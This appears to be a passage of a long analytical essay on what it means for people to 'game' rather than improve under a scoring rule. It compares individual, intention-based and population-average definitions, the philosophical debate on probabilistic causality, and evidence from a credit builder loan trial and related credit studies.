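The real-data test is much less convincing. It used 37,893 people enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and treated each state as an agent that might exaggerate diabetes diagnoses. There was no record of who had gamed, so Chang and colleagues compared the method's ranking of states with 104 state-level statistics. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which fits earlier suspicions. But the largest positive correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the next four had p-values between 0.05 and 0.12. If all 104 statistics were unrelated to the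 ranking, we'd still expect around five p-values below 0.05 by chance. The method also attributes every remaining difference between states to gaming, though some may come from better or worse care.

A person's disposition to game does not determine whether a particular response is gaming or improvement. A borrower who would try any trick to raise her score opens a credit line purely for the points. In March her paycheck is late, and she draws on the line to make a loan payment she would otherwise have missed, so her response was an improvement. A student takes a remedial course because he wants to learn, but he fails the next course just as he would have without it. If the remedial course raised his placement score, then he gamed by the individual definition, despite his sincere motive.

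Knowing dispositions helps an auditor decide whom to check first, but it can't establish whether a particular act was gaming, because even the reluctant Insurer 2 exaggerates a little.

### When an action only changes the odds

The harsh verdict on the student comes partly from counting only whether he passed. Suppose an action raises every applicant's chance of repaying from 60% to 65%. Out of a hundred applicants, we'd expect 60 to repay without it and 65 with it. If we counted only whether each person repaid, we would credit five people with improving and say the other 95 gamed, even though the action raised everyone's chance of repaying.

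If we classify people by realized outcomes, the number who are gaming depends on whether the action changes their luck. Suppose each person draws a number from 1 to 100 and repays if it is at most 60, or at most 65 with the action. If the draw is the same either way, then of every 100 people, 5 improve and 95 game. If the action leads to a fresh draw, 26 improve (40% would have defaulted, and 65% of those now repay), 21 are harmed and 53 game. The repayment rates are the same in both cases. It seems wrong for the number of people gaming to depend on something so remote from what the applicants did.

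*Russian roulette* (2024) compares a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7, where the spin of the cylinder is pure luck. We should prefer the second. But if we treat each person's two results as fixed facts and the spins as independent, switching to the safer revolver saves 14.3% of people (1/6 × 6/7) and kills 11.9% (1/7 × 5/6) who would have survived the other one. Anyone who gives a death caused more than 1.2 times the weight of a death prevented would then choose the riskier revolver. To avoid this, the paper proposes giving each person a chance of survival under each option and comparing those chances.

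*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula and Tamer, 2026) also defines an effect as the difference between a person's mean outcomes with and without the action. By this definition, all hundred applicants improved by 0.05 and nobody gamed.

Some statisticians would go further and stop comparing one person's two outcomes altogether. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that the two outcomes can never be observed together, and that pairing them makes sense only if the future is completely determined in advance. They also think the pairs are useless for decisions. If 49% of similar patients recover with treatment and 21% without, we should treat all of them, because any other rule that uses the same information leads to fewer recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) similarly argues that when the outcome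 is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die.

I find this objection persuasive about what to do next. A lender deciding whether to encourage credit lines can work with probabilities and doesn't need to know who would have defaulted. But an accusation of gaming is about something a person has already done, and good average results don't refute it. The objection does weaken the reading in terms of realized outcomes. On that reading, if nothing determines whether a borrower would have repaid without the line, nothing determines whether she gamed. The reading in terms of chances still works, as long as each person has their own chance of repaying.

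That condition matters because a chance calculated from the applicant's file is the average for everyone with the same file. The line might raise one applicant's chance from 60% to 80% and lower another's from 60% to 50%, but if their files are identical, the lender sees a 5-point increase for both. To say that the first improved and the second was harmed, we need their chances given U as it stood when they acted. If we use only the file, the individual view becomes a view about subgroups.

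De Paula and Tamer show that fixed outcomes and personal chances can produce the same averages in a single snapshot of data, so we can't tell from the snapshot which description is right. Repeated observations can help if the person's chances stay stable. We can learn something about a borrower's own chances from sixty monthly payments, some made with a credit line open and some without, but very little from one loan that she either repays or doesn't.

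It is better to judge a response by its effect on the person's chance of repaying than by whether they actually repay, because a layoff a year later then doesn't change the verdict. The lender still needs realized outcomes to add up its losses. When we use chances, however, effects of exactly zero become rare. A card that raises someone's chance of repaying by a hundredth of a point would count as improvement, so in practice we have to decide how small an effect to ignore, or just report its size.

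### What intention adds

Intention is separate from both effect and disposition. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) offers a simple test. Roughly, a person intended an outcome if she wouldn't have acted if the act couldn't affect it. For the credit line, we can ask whether she would have opened it if it couldn't change her score, and whether she would have opened it if it couldn't change her ability to repay.

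Anyone who responds strategically acts, by definition, because of the score, so the first question doesn't separate gamers from improvers. The second does better, but it separates people by what they hoped for rather than by what happened. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes intention depend on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. A borrower who gets a second card because she wrongly believes it will make her more reliable still intends to improve. The borrower who drew on her line in March intended only to gain points, and the payment she made was a lucky side effect.

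Intention therefore matters for blame. The student who learned nothing from his course raised his score without changing his result, but that wasn't his aim, and most people would hesitate to call him a gamer. Intention also helps predict what people will do when the rule changes. Someone who opened a credit line only for the points has no reason to open another once the points are gone, while someone who wanted credit available in case a paycheck came late may well open one anyway.

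## The view that gaming is a property of a rule applied to a population

On the third view, "gaming" describes a rule, and only relative to the population the institution applies it to. A lender choosing a scoring formula can't find out what each borrower intended, or what she would have done without the credit line, but it can find out whether borrowers as a group repay more often once they have responded to the formula. On this view, the word only needs to describe that group result, even though individual borrowers open credit lines for different reasons and with different results.

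Miller and colleagues state this view precisely. A person with features $x$ responds to a rule $f$ by moving to new features, $\Delta(x, f)$. In the notation used for individuals above, the improvement that $f$ incentivizes is

$$I(f) = E\big[\,Y(\Delta(X, f), U) - Y(X, U)\,\big],$$

which is the mean outcome after people respond minus the mean outcome before. If $I(f)$ is above zero, $f$ "incentivizes improvement". Otherwise, it "incentivizes gaming".

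Miller and colleagues start from the same quantity as the individual view, but they average it over everyone before they attach a label.

They compare $I(f)$ to what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated, the average effect among the people who got a treatment. In a drug study, this can differ from the average over all patients because the people who take the drug may be the ones it helps most. The treatment in $I(f)$ is exposure to the rule, not the credit line. Since the institution scores everyone in the model, everyone is treated, including people who do nothing in response and so have an effect of zero. If the lender in the earlier example also scored a second hundred people who ignored the formula, $I(f)$ would drop from +0.10 to +0.05, though nothing would have changed for the first hundred.

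A trial that assigned credit lines at random would therefore measure the effect of a line on whoever received one. That is slightly different from the effect on people who open a line for the points, because they are a selected group, mostly people who had just missed the cutoff.

### One rule for many people

The best argument for this view is that the rule is what the designer chooses. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality in the hope of raising productivity, though the study they cite suggests that this doesn't work. Such an employer has one policy for the whole staff. Perhaps the reward makes some people more productive and annoys others into doing less. Unless she can tell them apart in advance, she can only keep the reward or drop it, so she needs to know its average effect on the staff.

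She can also estimate that average without a structural model or a guess about anybody's U. If the company has many sites, she can introduce the award at a random half of them and compare their output with that of the other half.

The average also avoids the problem with luck. When everyone's chance of repaying rises from 60% to 65%, $I(f)$ is +0.05 whether or not the action leads to a fresh draw.

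Judging the rule as a whole also takes into account how people will respond to it, which we can't read off the features it uses. Miller and colleagues show this with a small model, which we can think of as practice $X$, skill $Y$ and a test result $Z$:

$$Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = Y + U_Z.$$

The rule scores people only on the test result, $Z$, which has no effect on skill. People can change practice, $X$, the test result, or both. Their cost function is quadratic, and its $C_{12}$ term measures how the two changes interact. If $C_{12}$ is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising each separately. When people respond optimally, $I(f) = -C_{12}$. With $C_{12} = -0.5$, everyone practices half a unit more and gains half a unit of skill, even though the rule doesn't score practice. With $C_{12} = +0.5$, everyone practices less and loses half a unit of skill. The rule and the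 causal relationships are the same in both cases, so the designer could not have predicted the result from a list of causal and non-causal features.

### The average within a subgroup

Miller and colleagues' second definition, $I(f; x)$, is a subgroup average, although they describe it as improvement at the level of individuals. It is the mean outcome after responding minus the mean outcome before, among everyone who starts with features $x$.

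If the lender records only debt, $I(f; x)$ is +0.50 for applicants without debt and −0.30 for those with it. Under the same cutoff at zero, the subgroup with debt is labeled gaming, though it includes 5 people who repay only because of the line. The subgroup without debt is labeled improving, though it includes 25 unaffected people.

The word "individual" would fit much of the earlier work, which assumes that a fixed function determines a person's true quality from their features $x$, so two people with the same $x$ must have the same true quality. Miller and colleagues call this the strongest possible causal model. Their own framework is more general because it adds U.

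### How the verdict depends on the mix

For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, $I(f)$ is the share of people who improve minus the share who are harmed. In the original example, this is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the rule incentivizes improvement, even though 70 of the hundred applicants don't improve.

Now suppose the lender expands into a city where 87.5% of applicants have debt instead of 50%. The formula and the credit line's terms stay the same, and so do the line's effects within each debt group. Of every hundred applicants, 15 now improve, 50 are unaffected and 35 are harmed. $I(f)$ is −0.20, so the same rule now incentivizes gaming. The change from improvement to gaming occurs once more than 62.5% of applicants have debt.

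By the individual definition, 50 in every hundred people are gaming in each place. The unaffected people add nothing to $I(f)$ because their effect is zero, so the verdict depends only on the balance between the other two groups. The table adds three more mixes.

| Improved | Unaffected | Harmed | $I(f)$ | The rule incentivizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | +0.10 | improvement |
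| 15 | 50 | 35 | −0.20 | gaming |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | gaming |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | gaming |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | +0.01 | improvement |

In the last row, 99 people raise their scores for nothing and the rule still incentivizes improvement. (A designer might want a cutoff somewhat above zero, but any cutoff would ignore the same differences.)

The three rows with the verdict "gaming" have little in common. When nobody's repayment changes, the lender loses some information and could respond by giving credit lines less weight in the formula. When the credit line improves 50 people and harms 50, it determines the outcome for every applicant. In the new city, the formula produces 20 extra defaults per hundred applicants, which is much worse than gaming in the ordinary sense. Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome, which fits only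 the first case. Their formal definition also includes net harm, because "otherwise" covers everything at or below zero.

A lender that records debt has some protection, because its two subgroup averages stay at +0.50 and −0.30 whatever the proportion of applicants in each subgroup. But those averages can still change if applicants differ in something the lender doesn't record. If applicants with debt in the new city were better at budgeting, for example, the average effect among them would be different, and their files wouldn't show why.

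### When the effects cancel exactly

A population can be so evenly balanced that no rule counts as incentivizing improvement. This matters for the main theorem in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, which is that designing a rule with $I(f) > 0$ is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

The proof imagines a machine that solves the design problem. We give it data and a cost function, and it returns either a rule with $I(f) > 0$ or the message that none exists. Suppose we know that A and B are directly linked but not which one causes the other. We then set up an artificial design problem:

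1. Treat B as the target outcome.
2. Make changes to A free, and changes to anything else too expensive to be worthwhile.
3. Ask the machine for a rule.

If A causes B, there should be a rule that gets people to change A in a way that raises B, and the machine will find it. If B causes A, changing A doesn't affect B, and the machine will find no such rule. Repeating this for each link reveals the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Passive observation generally can't reveal those directions, so anyone who can design good incentives must have causal knowledge from another source.

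The first of these two cases relies on an assumption. Whenever A causes B, there has to be some change to A, possibly depending on a person's other observed features, that raises the *mean* of B. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds when unobserved factors simply add to the outcome, given some technical conditions. Then they give an example where it fails:

$$Y = \varepsilon X,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an unobserved factor that is independent of $X$ and averages zero.

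Suppose $\varepsilon$ is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. A person who moves from $X = 1$ to $X = 3$ then gains 2 or loses 2. If $\varepsilon$ followed a normal distribution instead, the sizes of these changes would vary, but practically everyone's outcome would still change. The mean of $Y$ is zero whatever value of $X$ people move to, so $I(f)$ is zero for every rule and every rule incentivizes gaming. The machine therefore returns failure, and we would wrongly draw the arrow from $Y$ to $X$.

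A simple experiment would reveal the mistake. If we randomly set $X$ to 1 for some people and 3 for others, the first group would have outcomes of ±1 and the second ±3. $X$ affects $Y$, but it changes the spread and not the mean. The assumption therefore requires both that causes have effects and that those effects don't cancel out.

This assumption is mild for a theorem about finding causes. Even when effects differ across people, it would be a coincidence for them to cancel exactly. A negative average effect isn't a problem either, because people can make the opposite change. For example, if some applicants in the new city already had extra credit lines, closing them would raise repayment.

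For a criterion of gaming, though, near-cancellation is just as much of a problem and far more likely. A rule that improves 51 people and harms 49 satisfies the assumption, and it counts as incentivizing improvement because its $I(f)$ is +0.02. The assumption guarantees that some average isn't flat, but it doesn't limit how many people a rule can harm.

The same averaging affects a second result, about costs. Several earlier models assume that a change costs nothing unless it makes a person better qualified. In Miller and colleagues' version, a change is free exactly when it doesn't raise the average outcome among people with the same features. If the lender in the new city didn't record debt, opening a credit line would have to be free for everyone there, including the 15 in every hundred whom it improves. With $Y = \varepsilon X$, every change would be free. Constructing costs like these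 also requires causal knowledge, and the proof is much the same.

### An older dispute about the word "cause"

Philosophers argued about the same averages in the 1980s, when they asked what it means to say that smoking causes heart attacks in a population if it might affect people differently. Mayo (1986) discusses a definition by Ronald Giere that is very close to $I(f)$. Giere calls C a positive causal factor for E in a population if the mean of E would be higher if every member had C than if none did.

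Other philosophers required more of a cause than an effect on average. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, begins with a letter from her insurance company, which noted that its policyholders live longer than other people but that buying a policy would not make her live longer. To tell such correlations from causes, she compares people who are alike in every other factor that affects the outcome. If smokers happen to exercise a lot, they may have less heart disease than nonsmokers, even though smoking is bad for people who exercise and for people who don't. Comparing smokers who exercise with nonsmokers who exercise shows the harm. Her principle is that C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in *every* such group, or background context.

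Sometimes a factor works differently in different contexts. Cartwright's example is poison. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. She states a separate truth for each case (acid without alkali, alkali without acid, and the two together) rather than averaging them.

Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker condition, that C must raise the probability of E in at least one context and lower it in none. Ellery Eells kept the strict version but added more labels. Hitchcock (1993) describes the theory in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*. A factor is positive for E in a population if it raises the probability of E in all contexts, negative if it lowers it in all, neutral if it changes it in none, and mixed otherwise. The requirement that the direction of the effect be the same in every context is called contextual unanimity.

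We can apply these tests to the hundred applicants by treating each row of the original table as a context. Among the 50 applicants without debt, the line improves 25 and harms nobody, but 15 default with or without it. The line causes repayment in this group by Skyrms's condition, but not by Cartwright's, because of those 15. The 10 who always repay don't count against it, since Cartwright makes an exception for contexts where the outcome is certain anyway. Eells would call the line mixed. Once we add the applicants with debt, 20 of whom the line harms, it fails all three tests, although its average effect is still positive.

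John Dupré thought that unanimity was far too strict a requirement. *Probabilistic Causality* (Dupré, 1990) restates his main example. Suppose smoking raises the risk of lung cancer twelvefold on average but lowers it for a small minority with an unusual constitution. If causes must be unanimous, "smoking causes lung cancer" is false. And since we can probably never rule out such a minority, we have no good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer even if nobody like that exists, which would mean the tobacco industry's apologists were right. Dupré proposes instead that C causes E if it makes E more frequent in a fair sample, meaning one in which the other relevant factors are as common as in the population.

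Eells defended unanimity in *Probabilistic Causality*, in a reply to Dupré's earlier paper. He called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". In his best counterexample, smoking raises the risk of a heart attack among people who don't exercise and lowers it among people who do. On Dupré's account, whether smoking causes or prevents heart attacks then depends on how many people exercise.

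This example parallels the credit one, with exercise in place of debt. Dupré accepts the consequence and doesn't find it odd. If our biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected everyone's heart, and he doesn't see why our habits should matter less than our biochemistry. He says that finding a subgroup in which the effect reverses adds to the claim about the whole population rather than refuting it.

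He also raises two practical objections. The first is that a controlled experiment measures only an average effect, so on the unanimity view we would learn almost nothing from even a perfect experiment about what causes what in the population as a whole. The second is that there are too many contexts. With 31 relevant yes-or-no factors there are about two billion combinations, comparable to the number of people on Earth, so a typical context would contain about one person. A claim that all contexts agree is then roughly a claim about every individual, and we can't check it because we can't observe both of an applicant's outcomes.

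In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober holds that if smoking raises some people's chances of a heart attack and lowers others', there is no such thing as its causal role in the population as a whole. He uses a weighted average only to measure the strength of a factor that has passed the unanimity test. Papineau replies that people have to act before they know every relevant factor, and that if they had waited, nobody would have given up smoking for their health. So someone who doesn't know which context she is in should go by the average over the contexts she might be in.

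Weinberger argues in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that part of the appeal of unanimity came from a confusion. Eells argued that a higher probability on average isn't enough to show causation because the correlation may be spurious. That is a real danger, but we can avoid it without requiring the effect to be the same for everyone. Weinberger imagines that exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for people with a family history of it and by 10 points for everyone else. If a quarter of people have that history, the average effect is 12.5 points, and a sound study will find that figure even if nobody asks about family history. By the same reasoning, an $I(f)$ of +0.10 from a well-run experiment is a real causal effect.

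The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* concludes that the two sides mostly disagree about how to use the word "cause". They agree about which factors matter, and Eells even had a name for the average, the "average degree of causal significance". That seems right about smoking, but with gaming the choice of word affects the people it describes.

### Which reading a criterion for gaming needs

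Cartwright's own paper suggests that the answer depends on what we want the criterion for. Alongside her strict principle for causes, she has a separate one for strategies. If $K_j$ are the background contexts, then $S$ is an effective strategy for reaching a goal $G$ when

$$\sum_j P(G \mid S, K_j)\,P(K_j) > \sum_j P(G \mid K_j)\,P(K_j).$$

The left-hand side is how often $G$ would happen if everyone adopted $S$ and the contexts stayed as common as they are today. The right-hand side is how often $G$ happens now. If a rule leads everyone to do $S$, this condition is equivalent to $I(f) > 0$. So even a defender of unanimity uses the average when someone has to decide what to do, as a lender does when choosing a formula.

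But the average is a poor way to judge the action itself. In an example from Hitchcock, patients have a 20% chance of recovery on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose of a drug and 90% on a strong dose. If the patients who aren't on the moderate dose are split evenly between the other two, 55% of them recover, so the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. It would appear to help if there were more than five placebo patients for every two on the strong dose. Hitchcock objects that whether a moderate dose works should depend on chemistry and physiology, not on how many people happen to get something else.

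We can replace the drug in this example with studying. Suppose students pass a course 20% of the time with no preparation, 40% after a short prep class and 90% after a full term of work. A college announces that it will admit anyone with a certificate from the short class, and everyone takes the class and does no other preparation. If half the students used to do nothing and half used to work all term, the pass rate falls from 55% to 40%, and $I(f)$ is −0.15. If 80% used to do nothing and the rest worked all term, the pass rate rises from 34% to 40%, and $I(f)$ is +0.06.

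This verdict is correct about the college's rule, because in the first population the rule led half the students to give up a term of work. Applied to the short class itself, it is as silly as the verdict on the drug, since in both populations the class is better than nothing and worse than a term of work.

To describe the individual people who respond, we need a condition closer to unanimity than a positive average. If a response raises everyone's chance of a good outcome, as Cartwright's condition requires, we can conclude that nobody who makes it is gaming without examining each person. Skyrms's condition guarantees only that the response harms nobody. It holds for the 50 applicants without debt, even though 25 of them gamed. A positive average is weaker still and guarantees only that the response improved somebody.

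Dupré's example is persuasive partly because "smoking causes lung cancer" is not an accusation against anyone. The lucky minority can agree with it and keep smoking. But the claim "this formula incentivizes gaming" can lead the lender to distrust everyone who opened a credit line. In the city where most applicants have debt, that includes 15 people in every hundred who would have defaulted without one.

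## Evidence from credit: a loan that raised some scores and lowered others

The hundred applicants are made up, but Burke and colleagues studied a similar case in a randomized trial of a loan that people take out mainly to raise their credit scores. Opening one is almost by design a strategic response. The trial also tracked late payments, so it gives some evidence on whether repayment changed along with the scores.

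The product is a credit builder loan, which gives the borrower money only as she makes her payments. A credit union in St. Louis puts $600 of its own money into a locked savings account. The borrower makes 12 monthly payments of about $54, and after each one the credit union immediately releases $50 into her regular savings account. Over the year she pays about $648 and gets $600 back, so a year of entries on her credit report costs her about $48. The credit bureaus list the loan as an ordinary installment loan, meaning one with fixed regular payments, and a payment 30 days late hurts her record as it would on any other loan. The credit union doesn't check her credit report before approving her.

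### Two arms, one with an extra step

In late 2014 and early 2015, research staff approached customers in seven branches and found 1,531 members interested in the loan. Nearly two-thirds of them had less than $54 in their credit union accounts, and those with a credit score averaged about 560, compared with about 700 nationally.

The researchers randomly assigned 789 of them to a group that could open the loan on the spot. Staff told the other 742 that they first had to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education. The credit union rarely enforced this, and only six people started the course, but the requirement discouraged many people from taking the loan. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had opened a loan, compared with 12% of the second.

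Burke and colleagues then compared everyone in one arm with everyone in the other, whether or not they had opened the loan. The estimated average effect of easier access on scores was −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so an average effect of zero fits the data well.

This is the effect of the offer, which changed the decision of only about 18 in every 100 people. If the offer affected scores only by getting people to open the loan, the average effect on those 18 is about 5.5 times as large (1/0.18), and so is the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the people the offer persuaded runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 19, so the average effect of opening a loan is much less certain than the average effect of the offer.

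### Who gained points and who lost them

To check whether the loan had larger effects on some participants, even though the average effect was zero, the researchers used a causal forest, which grows many decision trees. Each tree splits participants by facts from before the trial, such as age, savings or existing debts. The method favors splits where the gap between the two arms differs greatly from one side to the other. A person's predicted effect comes from the gap between the arms among people who tend to land in the same branches. Burke and colleagues note that these predictions are also called "individualized treatment effects", but they are really subgroup average effects.

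A forest can find patterns in noise, so the predictions need checking on people whose data wasn't used to build the trees. If the predictions are right, the gap between the arms should be about 10 points larger among people whose predicted effect is 10 points higher. Six months into the trial, the gap was about 14 points larger, which would be very unlikely if the loan had the same effect on everyone (p = 0.002).

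The amount of installment borrowing people already had best explained the differences. Burke and colleagues measured it with an index that combines open installment loans and recent credit inquiries. After six months, the offer had raised scores by 15 points in the lowest third of this index (standard error 7) and lowered them by 17 points in the highest third (standard error 6). At 12 months the figures were +13 and −15. Multiplying by 5.5 gives the effect on people who opened the loan because of the offer, which is a gain of roughly 70 to 80 points in the lowest third and a loss of about 90 in the highest. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of around 35 points.

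The researchers picked this index out of 14 candidates partly because it performed best, which tends to exaggerate an effect. But the result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many candidates. There was also reason to expect it beforehand, because people with installment loans already have a recent credit history and less room in their budgets for another fixed payment.

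The evidence that the loan's effects differed between people was weaker at 12 months (p = 0.10) and gone by 18 months (p = 0.62). About two-thirds of borrowers had opened the loan within 30 days of the offer, and their 12 payments were over by month 18, so the effects may have faded. But the 18-month estimate was also much noisier, so large differences could have persisted undetected.

### The consumer bureau's version

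Many lenders probably read about the trial in *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had funded the trial. The report splits participants by whether they had any debt at the start. Its main conclusion matches the published article's, but several of its figures are inconsistent with each other.

According to the summary, people without debt gained 60 points more than people with debt. The offer raised scores by 8.9 points for people without debt and lowered them by 3.1 for people with debt, and scaling up the 12-point difference to account for take-up gives 60. But the body of the report also gives 60 points as the possible effect of opening a loan for someone without debt, and scaling up 8.9 points in the same way gives only about 45. A footnote gives different figures, +10 and −2, and assigns them to the two arms of the trial,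 which can't be right because an effect is a difference *between* the arms.

The other inconsistencies are smaller. According to the summary, opening a loan makes people without debt 24% more likely to have a credit score. The body gives the figure as "at least 25 percent" for everyone with access to the loan, whether or not they opened one, so the effect of opening one would be larger. The summary also links the loan to more late payments on other debts in general, but the table of results shows little or no effect overall and an increase only among people who already had installment loans.

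Borrowers who started without debt saw their scores rise on average, but they were more likely to be late on the credit builder loan. According to the agency's report, 45% of them were late at least once, compared with 36% of borrowers who started with debt.

### Repayment did not rise with the scores

All these results are about the score, but the target outcome is repayment. Burke and colleagues combined ten measures of late payments, collections and similar problems into one index and averaged it over the three follow-ups. Higher values mean worse repayment. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people differed at the start.

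| Existing installment borrowing | Effect of the offer on late payments | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest third | +0.03 SD | 0.06 |
| Middle third | 0.00 SD | 0.06 |
| Highest third | +0.22 SD | 0.08 |

In the highest third, repayment got worse. The index includes lateness on the credit builder loan, but the offer increased that lateness by a similar 8 to 10 percentage points in all three groups, so it can't explain why only one group got worse overall. The decline probably came mostly from loans people already had. The evidence that the highest third differs from the lowest is somewhat weak, with a p-value of 0.049, or 0.11 without the six-month follow-up. That follow-up is hard to interpret because some of the measures cover the previous full year, which includes months before the trial.

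The loan harmed this group on average, so the drop in their scores was warranted. In the lowest third, scores rose with no detectable change in repayment. In the made-up example, the loan greatly improved outcomes for applicants without debt and harmed those with debt, but only the harm appears here.

Across the whole sample, late payments rose by 0.08 SD (standard error 0.04). If we treat a push towards this loan as the rule, it therefore incentivizes gaming under Miller and colleagues' criterion. But "gaming" seems a poor description of people falling behind on their existing loans.

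### Three readings of a fifteen-point gain

In the lowest third, scores rose but the trial detected no improvement in repayment. Gaming is the most obvious explanation, but not the only one. A credit file with few entries (a "thin" file) gives a lender little information, so a year of payments may show something that was already true of the borrower. Repayment may also have improved by too little for the trial to detect.

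Some invented default rates show the difference. People in the lowest third started with an average score of about 535. Suppose that 30% of all borrowers who score 535 fall seriously behind over the next two years, and 27% of those who score 550. Here is what we would see in the lowest third under each reading:

| Reading | Fall behind without the offer (average score 535) | Fall behind with the offer (average score 550) |
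| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming | 30% | 30% |
| Information | 27% | 27% |
| Improvement | 30% | 27% |

The score gain is 15 points in every row. The people in the information row had always been as reliable as a typical borrower with a score of 550, and the loan corrected a score that was too low.

This case is a problem for the definition of gaming used here, which depends only on whether the target outcome changed. The definition treats the gaming and information rows the same, but a lender who relies on the score is worse off in the gaming row and better off in the information row. A borrower in the information row who was accused of fooling the lender could fairly reply that her old score was the misleading one. So when repayment hasn't changed, we also need to ask whether the score became more or less accurate.

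Some evidence supports the information reading. *Credit Scores (2024)* compares conventional scores with a machine-learning model of default and finds that conventional scores misclassify many borrowers and are biased against young people and people with low incomes. Length of credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in conventional scores but only 8% in the model's rankings, so some people with short histories probably have scores that are too low. Also, the scoring company gives someone a score only when it is confident enough in its prediction, so by the company's own standard, a person who gets a first score now has a more informative file.

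Other lenders may also see a new account as good news. *Building Credit Histories (2025)* uses credit bureau data to show that when a borrower opens an additional card, her existing lenders typically raise her limits, especially if she is new to credit. Its interpretation is that they take another lender's offer as a favorable sign. That inference makes sense for a credit card, because the other lender has presumably assessed her. Nobody has assessed a credit builder borrower in that way, but her file shows an ordinary installment loan, so a lender could easily assume that someone had.

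People who opened a loan went on to have scores about 11 points higher than people who didn't, after adjusting for their starting scores (standard error 3). Since the average effect of the offer was close to zero, Burke and colleagues conclude that these borrowers' credit was already improving. Choosing the loan therefore predicts a higher later score, but this result doesn't show whether it also predicts repayment.

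The change in credit mix fits the gaming interpretation better. In the lowest third, the offer increased the share of people with both an installment loan and a revolving account, such as a credit card, by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.7). The scoring formula rewards having both, so some of the 15 points may have come from simply having the loan. The high rate of late payments among borrowers without debt also makes it hard to believe that the gain came only from reliable people showing that they were reliable.

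The trial cannot rule out a small improvement in the lowest third. The confidence interval for the effect of the offer on this group runs from −0.09 to +0.14 SD. For people who opened the loan because of the offer, the interval is roughly −0.5 to +0.8 SD, so the trial could have missed an improvement of half a standard deviation. The index also includes late payments on the new loan, which could partly hide any improvement on other debts.

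### Which data would decide

Detecting an improvement would mainly require a bigger difference in take-up between the arms. If opening the loan improved repayment by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with the same design and the same 18-point difference in take-up would need more than 40,000 people with little installment borrowing to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lowest third had about 500. About 1,400 would be enough if everyone in one arm opened the loan and nobody in the other did. Researchers would also need to count late payments on other debts separately and follow people long enough for them to have other debts to repay.

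To tell whether a gain in scores was gaming or information, we would check whether people in each arm later default as often as other borrowers with the same scores. The gain was gaming if scores are about right without the loan and too high with it, and information if they are too low without it and about right with it. The lender would need this comparison for the lowest third in particular, because a score can become more accurate for one group and less accurate for another.

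The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states flatly that the loans did not affect how accurately scores predict repayment. In the later published article, Burke and colleagues write that their data are too limited for firm conclusions on this point. The more cautious position seems right, so the trial does not rule out any of the three readings for the people whose scores rose.

### Borrowed credit histories

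Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison have compared authorized users, Bong's example of gaming, with other people who had the same scores. The personal finance site Money (2026) describes their study, which used 16 years of credit records. Young adults who had been authorized users on a relative's card started with scores about 30 points higher than others their age, and the boost ranged from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the account.

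They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on payments than people who had the same initial score without such help. For those with long authorized-user histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their scores fell back after a few years, but many had already used the higher scores to get a loan.

We would expect this pattern from gaming, and it is evidence against the information reading for these accounts. The result probably differs from that of a credit builder loan because an authorized user's file gains somebody else's payment record, while a credit builder borrower has to make the payments herself.

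The comparison doesn't show that becoming an authorized user made anyone worse at repaying. Without the extra 30 points, these people would have had lower scores, and people with lower scores fall behind more often anyway. But the boost may have harmed some of them by helping them take on payments they couldn't manage. Authorized users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. To test for this harm, we would have to compare them with similar young people who never had the boost, rather than with people who reached the same score without it.

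Being an authorized user also doesn't help every score. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, looked at about 5,000 people with scores of 620 to 659 who became authorized users in the winter of 2024–25. Their average credit utilization rose from about 36% to 52%, which tends to lower a score. The company suggests that many had joined the account of someone with high balances or missed payments. The analysis had no comparison group, so some of the change could have other causes.

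### When the limit goes up

Whether easier credit leads to trouble depends partly on how much of it people use. Credit card limits are useful evidence because banks often raise them without being asked, so the borrower didn't seek the increase to improve her score. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, use monthly account data from large US card issuers for 2014 to 2024 and find that banks initiate 80% of limit increases. Borrowers use about a third of the extra credit from bank-initiated increases for debt they carry from month to month.

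This undoes part of the effect on utilization. If someone owes $1,000 on a $2,000 limit and the bank adds $1,000, her utilization drops from 50% to 33%. If she then borrows a third of the increase, it goes back up to 44%.

How much people borrow when their credit limit rises also varies with their credit score. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied 8.5 million US credit cards, using 743 cutoffs at which a small difference in score led to a jump in the limit. People just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so any difference in their borrowing should come from the limit. People with scores below 660 borrowed an extra 59 cents for each extra dollar of credit, and people with higher scores borrowed less of each extra dollar.

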